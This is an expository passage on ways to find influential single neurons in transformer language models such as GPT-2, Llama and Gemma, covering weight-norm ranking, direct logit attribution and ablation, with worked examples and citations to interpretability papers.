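# Finding influential single neurons in transformer language models by weight norm, logit attribution and ablation

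## How a neuron acts on a language model's output

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, the models that appear most often below, are all transformers. Each contains tens of thousands to millions of small units called neurons, and a few of these change the output far more than the rest. Researchers look for these influential neurons to explain what a model does, and sometimes to correct it. Finding them requires knowing how a neuron can affect the output.

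### The residual stream and the MLP block

The model starts by turning each token of the text into a vector, a list of numbers (1,024 of them in GPT-2 Medium). That vector then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts: attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP block, which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an output of the same length and adds it on, so that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, can write the state after layer i as a running sum:

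r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here a(i) is the output of the attention heads, m(i) is the output of the MLP block, and r(0) is the token's starting vector. The running sum, one vector per token position, is called the residual stream. Whatever a component adds stays in the sum until the end, unless a later component adds the opposite.

Neurons sit inside the MLP block. For GPT-2, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the block's output as

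MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where x is the residual stream after a normalisation step, W_in and W_out are weight matrices, and b_in and b_out are constant vectors. Training sets all four, and they stay fixed afterwards. The function σ acts on each entry separately. In GPT-2 it is GeLU, a curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and flattens large negative ones to nearly zero. A neuron is one entry of the vector σ(W_in x + b_in). Its address has the form layer.index, so 11.2378 is neuron 2378 of layer 11.

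The same equation, neuron by neuron, is

n_j = σ(w_in,j · x + b_j)

MLP(x) = n_1 w_out,1 + n_2 w_out,2 + … + b_out

The activation n_j is a single number that depends on the text, while the output weights w_out,j are a fixed column of W_out. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as adding its activation times this fixed vector to the residual stream. A neuron can therefore only move the stream along one line, whatever the input. In GPT-2, the movement is almost entirely in one direction because GeLU never falls below about −0.17.

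### Gated neurons in Llama and Gemma

Llama and Gemma have gated MLP blocks, in which each neuron has three weight vectors instead of two. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write the activation as a product:

n = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish(z) is z times the sigmoid of z, a curve much like GeLU, which Gemma uses instead. The Swish factor is called the gate branch, and the other factor, a plain dot product, is called the up branch. The neuron adds almost nothing when the gate branch is near zero. When the gate is open, the up branch sets both the size and the sign of the activation, which the neuron then multiplies by w_out as before.

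A gated neuron can therefore have a strongly negative activation and subtract its output weights from the residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze also point out that flipping the signs of w_in and w_out together leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, so the sign of w_out has no meaning on its own.

Neuron 28.2760 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raises the token "John" both after a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and after one about the author of the fourth Gospel. According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it works by subtracting w_out. Anyone who read w_out without checking the sign of the activation would wrongly conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

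### From the residual stream to a probability

After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream once more. GPT-2 does this with LayerNorm:

LN(x) = (x − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε) ⊙ γ + β

The mean and variance run over the entries of x, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Llama and Gemma use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean:

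RMSNorm(x) = x / √(mean(x²) + ε) ⊙ γ

The unembedding matrix W_U then turns the normalised vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 Small it maps 768 numbers to 50,257 logits. Finally, the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The probability of token t is exp(logit_t) divided by the sum of exp(logit) over the vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a neuron that added 5 to every logit would not change any probability.

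Researchers usually summarize the resulting distribution with one of two numbers, the loss or the entropy. The loss is −log p(correct token), which is small when the model gave the actual next token a high probability. The entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out, so it measures how uncertain the prediction is, regardless of which token is correct.

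A neuron can act on every token at once through the division in the normalisation step. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the entropy is 0.44 (with natural logarithms). Suppose a neuron in the last layer adds a long vector in a direction that W_U maps to almost nothing. The vector has almost no direct effect on the logits, but it doubles the standard deviation of the residual stream, so the normalisation divides everything else by twice as much. The logits become 2, 1 and 0. The ranking is the same, but the probabilities are now 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entropy has nearly doubled to 0.83. The loss rises from 0.14 to 0.41 if the top token is correct, and falls from 4.14 to 2.41 if the bottom token is correct.

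### Total, direct and frozen-norm effects

A neuron in the last layer can affect the logits only through the final normalisation and the unembedding. A neuron in an earlier layer can also affect them through any later attention head or MLP block, since each takes the residual stream as input and may respond to what the neuron added. Measurements of a neuron's influence differ in which of these routes they include.

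The usual experiment is an ablation, which replaces the neuron's activation with zero or with its average over some set of texts. The total effect is the change in the output when everything after the neuron is recomputed. The direct effect excludes changes that pass through later attention heads and MLP blocks, but still includes the final normalisation's adjustment to the altered residual stream. The frozen-norm effect excludes that adjustment too, by keeping the normalisation's divisor at its pre-ablation value.

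For a neuron in the last layer, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, write the residual stream after ablation as

x′ = x + (n̄ − n) w_out

where n̄ is the neuron's average activation. They compute the loss from W_U LN(x) and from W_U LN(x′), take the absolute difference, and average it over many tokens. Then they repeat the calculation with √(Var(x) + ε) in place of √(Var(x′) + ε). Because of the absolute value, a neuron that helps on half of the tokens and hurts on the other half gets a high score, even if the average loss would barely move without it.

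Freezing the divisor makes the arithmetic simple. If s is the frozen divisor, and one has first absorbed γ and the subtraction of the mean into W_U, the change in the logit of token t is

Δlogit_t = (n̄ − n) × (W_U w_out)_t / s

This is linear in the activation, and the weights alone determine which tokens' logits rise and which fall. Direct logit attribution, a common shortcut, uses the same product, multiplying a component's output by the unembedding and treating s as a constant. In the three-token example, the shortcut would show almost no effect, although the neuron nearly doubled the entropy.

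Papers use "direct effect" in two senses. Stolfo and colleagues hold the normalisation scale fixed when they compute it, while Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, let the scale change.

| Effect, as defined here | Later heads and MLP blocks | Final normalisation scale | Term in Stolfo and colleagues | Term in Baroni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
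| Total effect | respond | responds | total effect | not measured |
| Direct effect | do not respond | responds | total effect (the two coincide in the last layer) | direct effect |
| Frozen-norm effect | do not respond | stays fixed | direct effect | direct logit attribution |

The choice can make a large difference. Baroni and colleagues computed both versions for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens and measuring effects on the logit of the correct next token. The fixed-scale estimate differed from the direct effect by 49% on average (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). They also fine-tuned a copy of the model to run without LayerNorm, and in that copy the error was zero, as the algebra requires.

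The 49% does not apply to neurons, because an attention head is a much larger component. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues found no significant difference between the total effect and the frozen-norm effect. The exceptions were entropy neurons, which are final-layer neurons with large weights and little effect on the logits. Their frozen-norm effect was sometimes only a small fraction of the total.

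### Why look for single neurons

Many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes it partly to superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of neurons. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is observed in neurons, from superposition, which is one proposed cause.

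For some years, researchers treated this as a reason to study something other than single neurons. Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 Medium, each trained from a different random start. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one copy had activations that matched a neuron in the other copies clearly better than a random baseline did. They took this as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most behaviours, though the few that recurred were often interpretable. Much of the field moved to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

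Work from 2026 has reopened the question. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether Llama-3.1-8B picks a singular or a plural verb, and that neurons describe this behaviour as compactly as autoencoder features do. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues reported measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This model runs only some of its MLP blocks, the "experts", on each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations, the loss rose by 2.9%. They report that most neurons have one main function, though some are polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them, and found two unrelated concepts at once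 in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

A reply to Cammarata, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), objects that the sparsity figures came from a single model, and reports a similar test on 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model must keep on each token fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold. This suggests that a larger model spreads each prediction over more neurons, so any one of them is less likely to be decisive.

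A search for influential neurons doesn't have to settle this, because a neuron that responds to five unrelated things still adds a multiple of the same w_out every time, and one can measure how that changes the output. The effect is sometimes large. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma et al., 2026) studies a fault in the Gemma 4 models, which get stuck repeating themselves when asked for a long list, such as the 88 constellations. In the small E2B model, reversing the sign of one neuron's output weights stopped the loops, at least on the prompts and random seeds used to choose the edit. The 31B model needed changes to 1,062 neurons.

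More often, removing one neuron does very little. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that together favour words starting with a vowel after "an". They switched off all but a handful of the other MLP neurons in the same layers, then removed the six one at a time. The predictions hardly changed, and the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, stayed between 0.06 and 0.07. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing neuron 23.6134 alone raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

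The two cases can't be distinguished by a neuron's address, and models have many neurons. GPT-2 Medium has 98,304, with 4,096 in each of its 24 layers. Gemma-2-2B has 239,616, by the count in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), and Gemma 4 E4B has 430,080. For the 31B model, the figures that Lazaridis and colleagues report imply about 1.3 million.

The three methods for finding influential neurons measure different things. Weight norm measures how large a neuron's weights are, which anyone can compute from the model's files without running it. Logit attribution uses W_U w_out to identify which tokens the neuron's output weights would push up or down. Ablation measures how the output changes when the neuron is removed, which requires running the model. Testing every neuron of GPT-2 Medium separately on a single prompt takes 98,304 ablations.

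## Ranking neurons by weight norm

Sorting neurons by the length, or norm, of their weight vectors takes the least compute of any search for influential neurons. The norm of a neuron's output weight vector w_out, written ‖w_out‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. At the same activation, a neuron with an output vector twice as long moves the residual stream twice as far.

### The weight-decay argument

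Most training runs for language models use weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a small fraction at every step. In its simplest form, this amounts to minimising

loss + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where λ sets the strength of the decay. A neuron's own share of the penalty is λ/2 times ‖w_in‖² + ‖w_out‖². Gurnee and colleagues hypothesised that neurons with large norms would be more interesting or important than others because they cost more. Stolfo and colleagues argue along the same lines about neurons with long output vectors that barely touch the logits: since training preserved these expensive weights, the neurons probably matter in some other way.

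The argument has an exact version. Multiply w_out by a factor a, and suppose that training has reached a minimum, so that no small change in a improves the total. Setting the derivative at a = 1 to zero gives

d(loss)/da = −λ‖w_out‖²

Lengthening the vector by 1% would therefore lower the loss by about 0.01 × λ‖w_out‖². For a neuron with twice the norm, the reduction would be four times as large. But removing the neuron means reducing a all the way to 0, and the loss can change nonlinearly over that range, so the norm does not determine how much ablation would raise the loss.

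The choice of optimiser weakens the argument further. Many language models train with AdamW, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so weak and strong gradients produce steps of similar length. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, analysed the case in which random noise dominates the gradients and the length of a weight vector has no effect on the network's output. Under AdamW, the norm then settles near

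‖w‖ ≈ √(ηC / 2λ)

where η is the learning rate and C is the number of entries. The size of the gradient has dropped out. With a learning rate of 0.0003, a λ of 0.1 and 1,024 entries, the formula gives 1.24 for a useful neuron and a useless one alike. For plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, the corresponding formula does contain the size of the gradient.

This is a limiting case, because the length of an MLP neuron's weights in GPT-2 or Llama usually does affect the output. It still suggests that a neuron's norm means little until it is compared with the norms of other neurons in the layer. A weight vector's norm stays well above the typical value only if gradients keep increasing it enough to counter weight decay.

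### Computing the ranking

Gurnee and colleagues and Stolfo and colleagues prepare the weights in the same way before measuring anything. For GPT-2, the procedure is:

1. Fold the normalisation parameters into the next matrix. The LayerNorm before the MLP block multiplies by γ and adds β, so replace W_in with W_in diag(γ) and b_in with b_in + W_in β.
2. Centre the input weights by subtracting from each neuron's w_in the mean of its entries. LayerNorm has already removed the mean from x, so this part of w_in never has any effect.
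3. Centre the output weights in the same way. Every component that reads the residual stream applies LayerNorm first, which deletes whatever a neuron added equally to all entries.
4. Compute ‖w_out‖, or ‖w_in‖² + ‖w_out‖², and rank the neurons within each layer.

Centring can reduce a large norm to zero. For example, an output vector with four entries of 5 has a norm of 10, but every later LayerNorm would remove it by subtracting the mean. Steps 2 and 3 do not apply to Llama and Gemma, because RMSNorm does not subtract the mean. Folding still applies to both the gate weights and the up weights.

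Folding changes the input norm but not the output norm. During training, weight decay penalised the original w_in, but the folded version determines how strongly the neuron responds to the normalised residual stream. The weight-decay argument treats the norms of these two vectors as the same. If every entry of γ were 2, the folded norm would be twice the norm that was penalised.

Ranking neurons within each layer removes any difference in typical norm between layers. Gurnee and colleagues used within-layer percentiles for this reason when they compared neurons across layers and models.

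Computing the output norms for GPT-2 Medium takes about 100 million multiplications, fewer than it takes to process a single token with the model. Stolfo and colleagues ran their weight analyses on a laptop and their ablations on a data-centre GPU, where the longest run took about 12 hours.

### What the ranking yielded in GPT-2 Medium

Gurnee and colleagues used a replication of GPT-2 Medium, so their neuron addresses do not apply to OpenAI's original release. Most of the neurons with the largest norms responded to the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that opens the text. The researchers judged these neurons relatively uninteresting based on what activates them, but a neuron that fires only on the first token could still affect the rest of the text through attention.

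Neuron 23.945, in the last layer, had the 15th largest norm. It adjusts how confident the model is without favouring particular tokens. It stood out because its output weights had the most even effect on the logits of any neuron in the model, which is unusual for a neuron with a large norm. Its norm alone would not have distinguished it from the 14 neurons ranked above it.

Large norms also correlate with another sign of importance, recurrence across training seeds. In GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M (a small open model), Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that recur across seeds typically had a larger ‖w_in‖² + ‖w_out‖² than other neurons in the same layer. The recurring neurons also had strongly negative input biases, so they were inactive on most tokens and occasionally very active. The researchers inferred from the large norms that these neurons are important, but that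 inference again relies on the weight-decay argument. The comparison does show that large norms are not just accidents of one training run.

Katz and Belinkov (2023) came across high-norm neurons in GPT-2 Medium earlier, by looking at activations, in *VISIT*. While building a tool that draws the most active parts of the model as a graph, they noticed that some neurons appeared in every example. To check this, they ran 100 factual prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "The capital of Norway is". In each layer from 18 to 23, at least one of the 4,096 neurons was among the 100 most active on more than 85% of the prompts.

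These neurons had exceptionally high norms, and their output weights spread their effect widely over the vocabulary. In layer 19, the output vectors had three very large entries. Katz and Belinkov suggested that such neurons add a roughly constant bias to the residual stream, and named them regularization neurons. They did no ablations to test this guess about function.

Large norms occur both in neurons that are almost always active and in neurons that rarely fire, so the norm alone does not distinguish the two.

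### One function, many norms

A more basic problem is that two neurons can do exactly the same thing and have very different norms. Take a gated neuron without biases, as in Llama. Its contribution to the residual stream is

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

Multiplying the up weights w_in by c and dividing w_out by c leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged for every input, because the two factors cancel. Everything the model computes afterwards is also unchanged. Gerstner and Schütze pointed out the case c = −1, which flips the signs of w_in and w_out.

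Suppose that ‖w_in‖ is 1 and ‖w_out‖ is 3, and that on some token the gate branch is 2 and the up branch is 0.6. With c = 10, the possible scores change as follows:

| Score | Original neuron | Rescaled neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Output norm, ‖w_out‖ | 3 | 0.3 |
| Sum of squares, ‖w_in‖² + ‖w_out‖² | 10 | 100.09 |
| Activation, n | 1.2 | 12 |
| Product of norms, ‖w_in‖ × ‖w_out‖ | 3 | 3 |
| Length of contribution, \|n\| × ‖w_out‖ | 3.6 | 3.6 |

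The output norm falls to a tenth while the sum of squares rises tenfold, so the neuron could move to the bottom of the first ranking and the top of the second even though the model behaves the same. Ranking by activation alone has the same flaw, which matters for tools that show only the most active neurons. This rescaling does not change the last two scores.

The problem is well known for networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines the operation as multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor c and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor. This leaves the network's output unchanged because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) whenever c is positive. A negative c would not work because it would turn the neuron on where it used to be off. *Scale redundancy and soft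 gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) describes the resulting flat directions in weight space, along which the norms vary arbitrarily while the loss stays constant.

GPT-2's activation function, GeLU, doesn't allow an exact rescaling. GeLU(z) equals z × Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the rescaled neuron computes

GeLU(cz) / c = z × Φ(cz)

With c = 10, an input of z = 1 gives 1.00 instead of 0.84, and z = −0.5 gives almost 0 instead of −0.15. At z = 3 the difference is only about 0.004. The rescaling therefore barely changes the function of a neuron whose inputs are almost always far from zero, but noticeably changes it for one whose inputs are often close to zero. The gate weights in Llama and Gemma cannot be rescaled exactly either, because Swish and GeLU both curve near zero.

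### How far training fixes the balance

Weight decay removes much of this freedom in principle. Among all the rescaled versions of a gated neuron the loss is the same, so only the penalty differs:

c²‖w_in‖² + ‖w_out‖² / c²

The sum of squares is smallest when its two terms are equal. In the example above, that happens at c = √3, where both norms are 1.73 and the sum is 6. If training reached a minimum of the penalised loss, every neuron's up weights and output weights would have equal norms, and ranking by output norm would give the same order as ranking by the product of the two norms.

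How close a model comes to this balance depends on how long it trains. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues showed in *Neural Mechanics* (2020) that without weight decay, and in the limit of infinitely small steps, training never changes the difference between the squared norms of a ReLU neuron's input weights (including the bias) and output weights, so any initial imbalance would remain. The same algebra applies to the up and output weights of a gated neuron.

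With weight decay added to the equation, the difference shrinks to e^(−2λt) times its initial value, where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a λ of 0.1, 10,000 steps would leave 55% of the initial difference, and 100,000 steps would leave 0.25%.

Models often start near balance. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), the incoming and outgoing norms of a ReLU neuron stay nearly equal throughout training if the initial weights are small. This follows from the conservation law, because the difference between the norms starts close to zero. For a ReLU raised to a power p of at least 2, the incoming norm should instead be √p times the outgoing norm. A constant ratio does not affect the ranking of neurons within a layer.

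The finite steps and random batches of data used in real training disturb the balance. Kunin and colleagues note that the conservation laws break down in practice, as they did in an image-recognition network trained with SGD. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) shows that when this rescaling is possible, SGD moves towards the version of the network in which the gradient noise on the two sides balances, and that version does not necessarily have equal norms.

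AdamW breaks the conservation law because it rescales every gradient entry separately, and the law depends on an exact relation between the gradients on the two sides of the neuron. For a Llama or Gemma model, it is therefore safer to check the balance by computing ‖w_in‖ / ‖w_out‖ for each neuron than to assume it. If the ratio is about the same throughout a layer, the output norm is a fair basis for ranking. If it varies widely, the product ‖w_in‖ × ‖w_out‖ is better. The product still leaves out the gate weights, whose length does change the neuron's function.

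Weight norm can mislead even when neurons are balanced, because several neurons can share one computation. If a balanced ReLU neuron is replaced with nine identical copies, each with its input weights, bias and output weights divided by 3, the copies together compute exactly what the original did, with the same total penalty. But each copy has a third of the original's norm and would rank much lower.

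Gurnee and colleagues suggested weight decay as one possible reason for the many similar neurons they saw, including 105 that respond to the beginning-of-sequence token. But when they compared the weights directly, they found very few literal duplicates.

### Normalisation after the MLP block

Gemma 2 needs another correction. It normalises the output of each MLP block with an RMSNorm before adding it to the residual stream. If m is the sum of all neuron contributions in the block, a single neuron adds

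n × (γ ⊙ w_out) / √(mean(m²) + ε)

where γ is the learned scale of this extra normalisation. The vector that reaches the residual stream therefore points along γ ⊙ w_out, which can differ a great deal from w_out. Suppose that γ is (0.1, 5), and that one neuron has output weights (4, 0) and another (0, 1). By raw norm the first is four times as large. After multiplication by γ, the norms are 0.4 and 5, and the second is more than twelve times as large.

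Multiplying all the output weights in the block by 10 would also multiply m by 10, and the normalisation would cancel the change almost completely. Comparing raw output norms between two layers of Gemma 2 is therefore meaningless. Within a layer, all neurons share the same divisor on a given token, so a ranking by ‖γ ⊙ w_out‖ is still usable. But the divisor changes from token to token and depends on the other neurons in the block, so the weights alone don't determine the length of a neuron's contribution.

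### Taking activations into account

A neuron that never fires has no effect, however large its output weight norm. Multiplying the norm by the absolute activation corrects for this. It also removes the rescaling problem, since |n| × ‖w_out‖ is the length of the vector the neuron adds. Averaging this length over a sample of text gives one score per neuron.

Averaging contributions over tokens can reverse a ranking by output norm. Suppose one neuron has an output norm of 4 and an activation of 3 on one token in a thousand, and zero on the rest. Its average contribution has a length of 0.012. A second neuron has an output norm of 1 and an activation of 0.5 on half of all tokens, so its average contribution has a length of 0.25, about twenty times as large. But when the first neuron fires, it adds a vector of length 12, while the second never adds one longer than 0.5.

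Ranking neurons by their average influence works well for finding those that matter to the model's overall loss. To find the cause of a rare behaviour, it is better to rank them by their maximum influence, or by their influence on the prompts that show the behaviour. The neurons that recur across seeds tend to have large norms and fire rarely, so an average over ordinary text would rank many of them lower.

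If one of the always-active neurons that Katz and Belinkov found has nearly the same activation on every token, it adds a large but almost constant vector to the residual stream. By the ablation formula from Stolfo and colleagues, replacing its activation n with the average n̄ moves the stream by |n̄ − n| × ‖w_out‖, which is close to zero for such a neuron, while replacing it with zero moves the stream by the full |n| × ‖w_out‖. A score for variable influence should therefore use the typical deviation from the mean instead of the typical activation.

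These scores require running the model, but one pass over the sample covers every neuron. They still measure only how far a neuron moves the residual stream. Two contributions of equal length can have very different effects on the output if later components are sensitive to only one of their directions.

### The angle between input and output weights

Some weight statistics do not depend on vector length. The most studied is the cosine similarity between w_in and w_out, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. A positive cosine means that the neuron adds more of the direction it detects in the residual stream, and a negative one means that it removes some of that direction.

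Gurnee and colleagues plotted the cosine between each neuron's input and output weights against how often the neuron fires, in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-160M. Almost all neurons that fire very often had input and output weights in nearly opposite directions. Most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the layers, and they did not tend to recur across seeds. The cosine rarely fell outside the range from about -0.8 to 0.8. The researchers said they did not fully understand these patterns.

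Gerstner and Schütze extended the method to 12 gated models, including versions of Llama, Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. A gated neuron has two vectors on the input side, so they compared both with the output weights and sorted neurons into six classes, using 0.5 as the threshold for a clear similarity:

| Up weights and output weights | Gate weights similar to output weights, in either sign | Gate weights not similar to output weights |
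|---|---|---|
| Similar | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| Opposite | depletion | conditional depletion |
| Neither | proportional change | orthogonal output |

The threshold is far above chance, since in Llama-3.2-3B, where the vectors have 3,072 entries, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.018. A quarter of the model's neurons fell outside the "orthogonal output" class, as did about half of those in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of that quarter were conditional enrichment neurons, which amplify a direction only when the gate detects a different one.

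In all 12 models, the median cosine between up weights and output weights was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last layers. In GPT-2, by contrast, most depletion neurons are in the early layers, so results from older models may not apply to newer ones.

The description of the method doesn't mention normalisation parameters. If the calculation also left them out, the figures for Gemma 2 are for w_out, not the rescaled vector that reaches the residual stream.

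The labels can also mislead about individual neurons. Gerstner and Schütze examined neuron 31.9634 of the open model OLMo-7B, classified from its weights as a depletion neuron for the word "again". When "again" was a plausible next word, the neuron sometimes strengthened it. In these cases the gate branch was slightly below zero, so Swish returned a small negative number, which reversed the sign of the neuron's contribution. The classes describe the effect that a neuron's weights suggest it has on a direction. How much the model depends on these neurons remains untested, because Gerstner and Schütze left ablations to future work.

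Other statistics compare a neuron's weights with the vocabulary. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, use kurtosis, which is high when a weight vector strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest. They tested it on neurons that earlier work had tied to specific concepts and whose removal damaged the model's knowledge of those concepts. In Llama-2-7B, the median neuron in this group had a higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers. In OLMo-7B, the figure was 95%.

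## Reading what a neuron promotes from its output weights

The length of w_out determines how far a neuron moves the residual stream, but not which predictions change. To find those predictions, researchers multiply w_out by the unembedding matrix W_U to get one number for each token in the vocabulary. A positive activation raises the logits of tokens with positive numbers and lowers the logits of tokens with negative numbers. Both this calculation and the version for a particular prompt are called direct logit attribution.

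### From the logit lens to single neurons

The idea came from the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream after a middle layer, as if the model ended there. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, describes this as setting the outputs of all later attention and MLP blocks to zero.

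In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described the residual stream as a running sum. The unembedding is a matrix multiplication, so one can apply it to each term of the sum separately. In 2022, Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to the output vectors of single neurons. Avrahamy and colleagues summarize that work as showing that a neuron's output vector often promotes a small set of tokens with related meanings.

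### A fixed list and a score for each prompt

Direct logit attribution has two forms. The simpler one needs only the weights:

effect list = W_U w_out

As before, W_U here includes the scale γ of the final normalisation and, for GPT-2, the mean subtraction. For Gemma 2, w_out must first be multiplied by the scale of the extra normalisation after the MLP block.

The other form gives the effect on token t for a particular prompt x:

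DLA_t(x) = n(x) × (W_U w_out)_t / s(x)

Here n(x) is the neuron's activation on prompt x, and s(x) is the number the final normalisation divides the residual stream by on that prompt. Researchers save both during an ordinary run of the model. If the list entry for "1970" is 0.8, the activation is 5 and the divisor is 10, the neuron adds 0.4 to the logit of "1970". That multiplies the odds of "1970" against an unaffected token by about 1.5. On another prompt with the same divisor but an activation of 0.05, the neuron would add only 0.004, although its list is the same.

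With the divisor fixed, the scores of all components add up to the model's logit, apart from a constant. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses this method to split the correct token's logit among whole attention and MLP blocks. One run of the model is enough to score every neuron.

### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Nobody can read 98,304 lists of 50,257 tokens, so Gurnee and colleagues sorted the neurons of GPT-2 Medium by the shape of their lists. Two of the statistics they used are skew and kurtosis. If z is an entry in the list, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the vocabulary, then

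skew = mean of ((z − μ) / σ)³

kurtosis = mean of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

Skew is positive when the extreme values are mostly at the top of the list and negative when they are mostly at the bottom. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens stand out. Subtracting 3 from it gives a normal distribution a kurtosis of zero, but some papers skip this step.

One neuron in GPT-2 Medium raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which usually stand for years, and leaves most other logits almost unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues call this a prediction neuron. They also found a suppression neuron that lowers the logits of the same range of numbers. A partition neuron raises the logits of one part of the vocabulary and lowers those of the other part. Their example raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers those of tokens that do not.

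The table shows how the statistics separate the three types in an idealised case, where 300 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are years.

| Type | Effect list | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 for years, 0 for the rest | 0.006 | 12.8 | 163 |
| Suppression | −1 for years, 0 for the rest | 0.006 | −12.8 | 163 |
| Partition | +0.5 for half of the tokens, −0.5 for the other half | 0.25 | 0 | −2 |

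Real lists are noisier, and most neurons fit none of the three types. Entropy neurons, whose lists have almost no variance, are at the opposite extreme from partition neurons.

Skew and kurtosis do not depend on the size of the effect. If w_out were scaled down tenfold, both would stay the same, but the neuron would change each logit by only a tenth as much. A neuron with high kurtosis is easy to describe, but determining whether it is influential still requires its norm and activation.

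A token with an unusually long vector in W_U tends to land near the top or bottom of many neurons' lists. Avrahamy and colleagues had to exclude "glitch tokens", which were rare in the training data and have vectors of extreme lengths, because their search kept leading to them. When Gurnee and colleagues compared layers, they used the cosine between w_out and each token's vector, which removes the effect of length.

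The list can also show that a neuron suppresses tokens that its activations alone might suggest it predicts. For example, the suppression neurons for years fire far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues think that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. GPT-2 Medium has several prediction and suppression neurons for the same kind of token, and the researchers suggest that these work as an ensemble, with partly independent errors that average out. If so, removing any one of them might have little effect.

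### Where the types occur

In all five copies of GPT-2 Medium, prediction neurons become more common from about the middle layer until near the very end, where suppression neurons abruptly become much more numerous. This pattern might have been an artifact of GPT-2 using the same matrix to read tokens in and to compute logits, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and got largely the same results. They concluded that late MLP blocks both promote and suppress tokens, whereas Geva and colleagues had emphasised promotion. They also suggested that the model first builds up candidate predictions and then sharpens or calibrates them.

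Later work found similar patterns in newer models. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze classified 1,319 neurons as prediction neurons and 410 as suppression neurons, mostly in the final layers. Together these are about 0.5% of the model's 352,256 neurons, but that percentage depends heavily on their threshold, a kurtosis above 231. They also counted exactly 1,000 partition neurons, but they chose the variance threshold to produce that number, so it doesn't show how common the type is.

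*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) extends the count of prediction and suppression neurons to models that run the same block of layers several times before a final set of layers, the coda. These neurons are mostly in the coda, which runs only once. In one model, Ouro, they also occur in the repeated block, so the same neuron can add to the residual stream on every pass.

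### The sign problem in gated models

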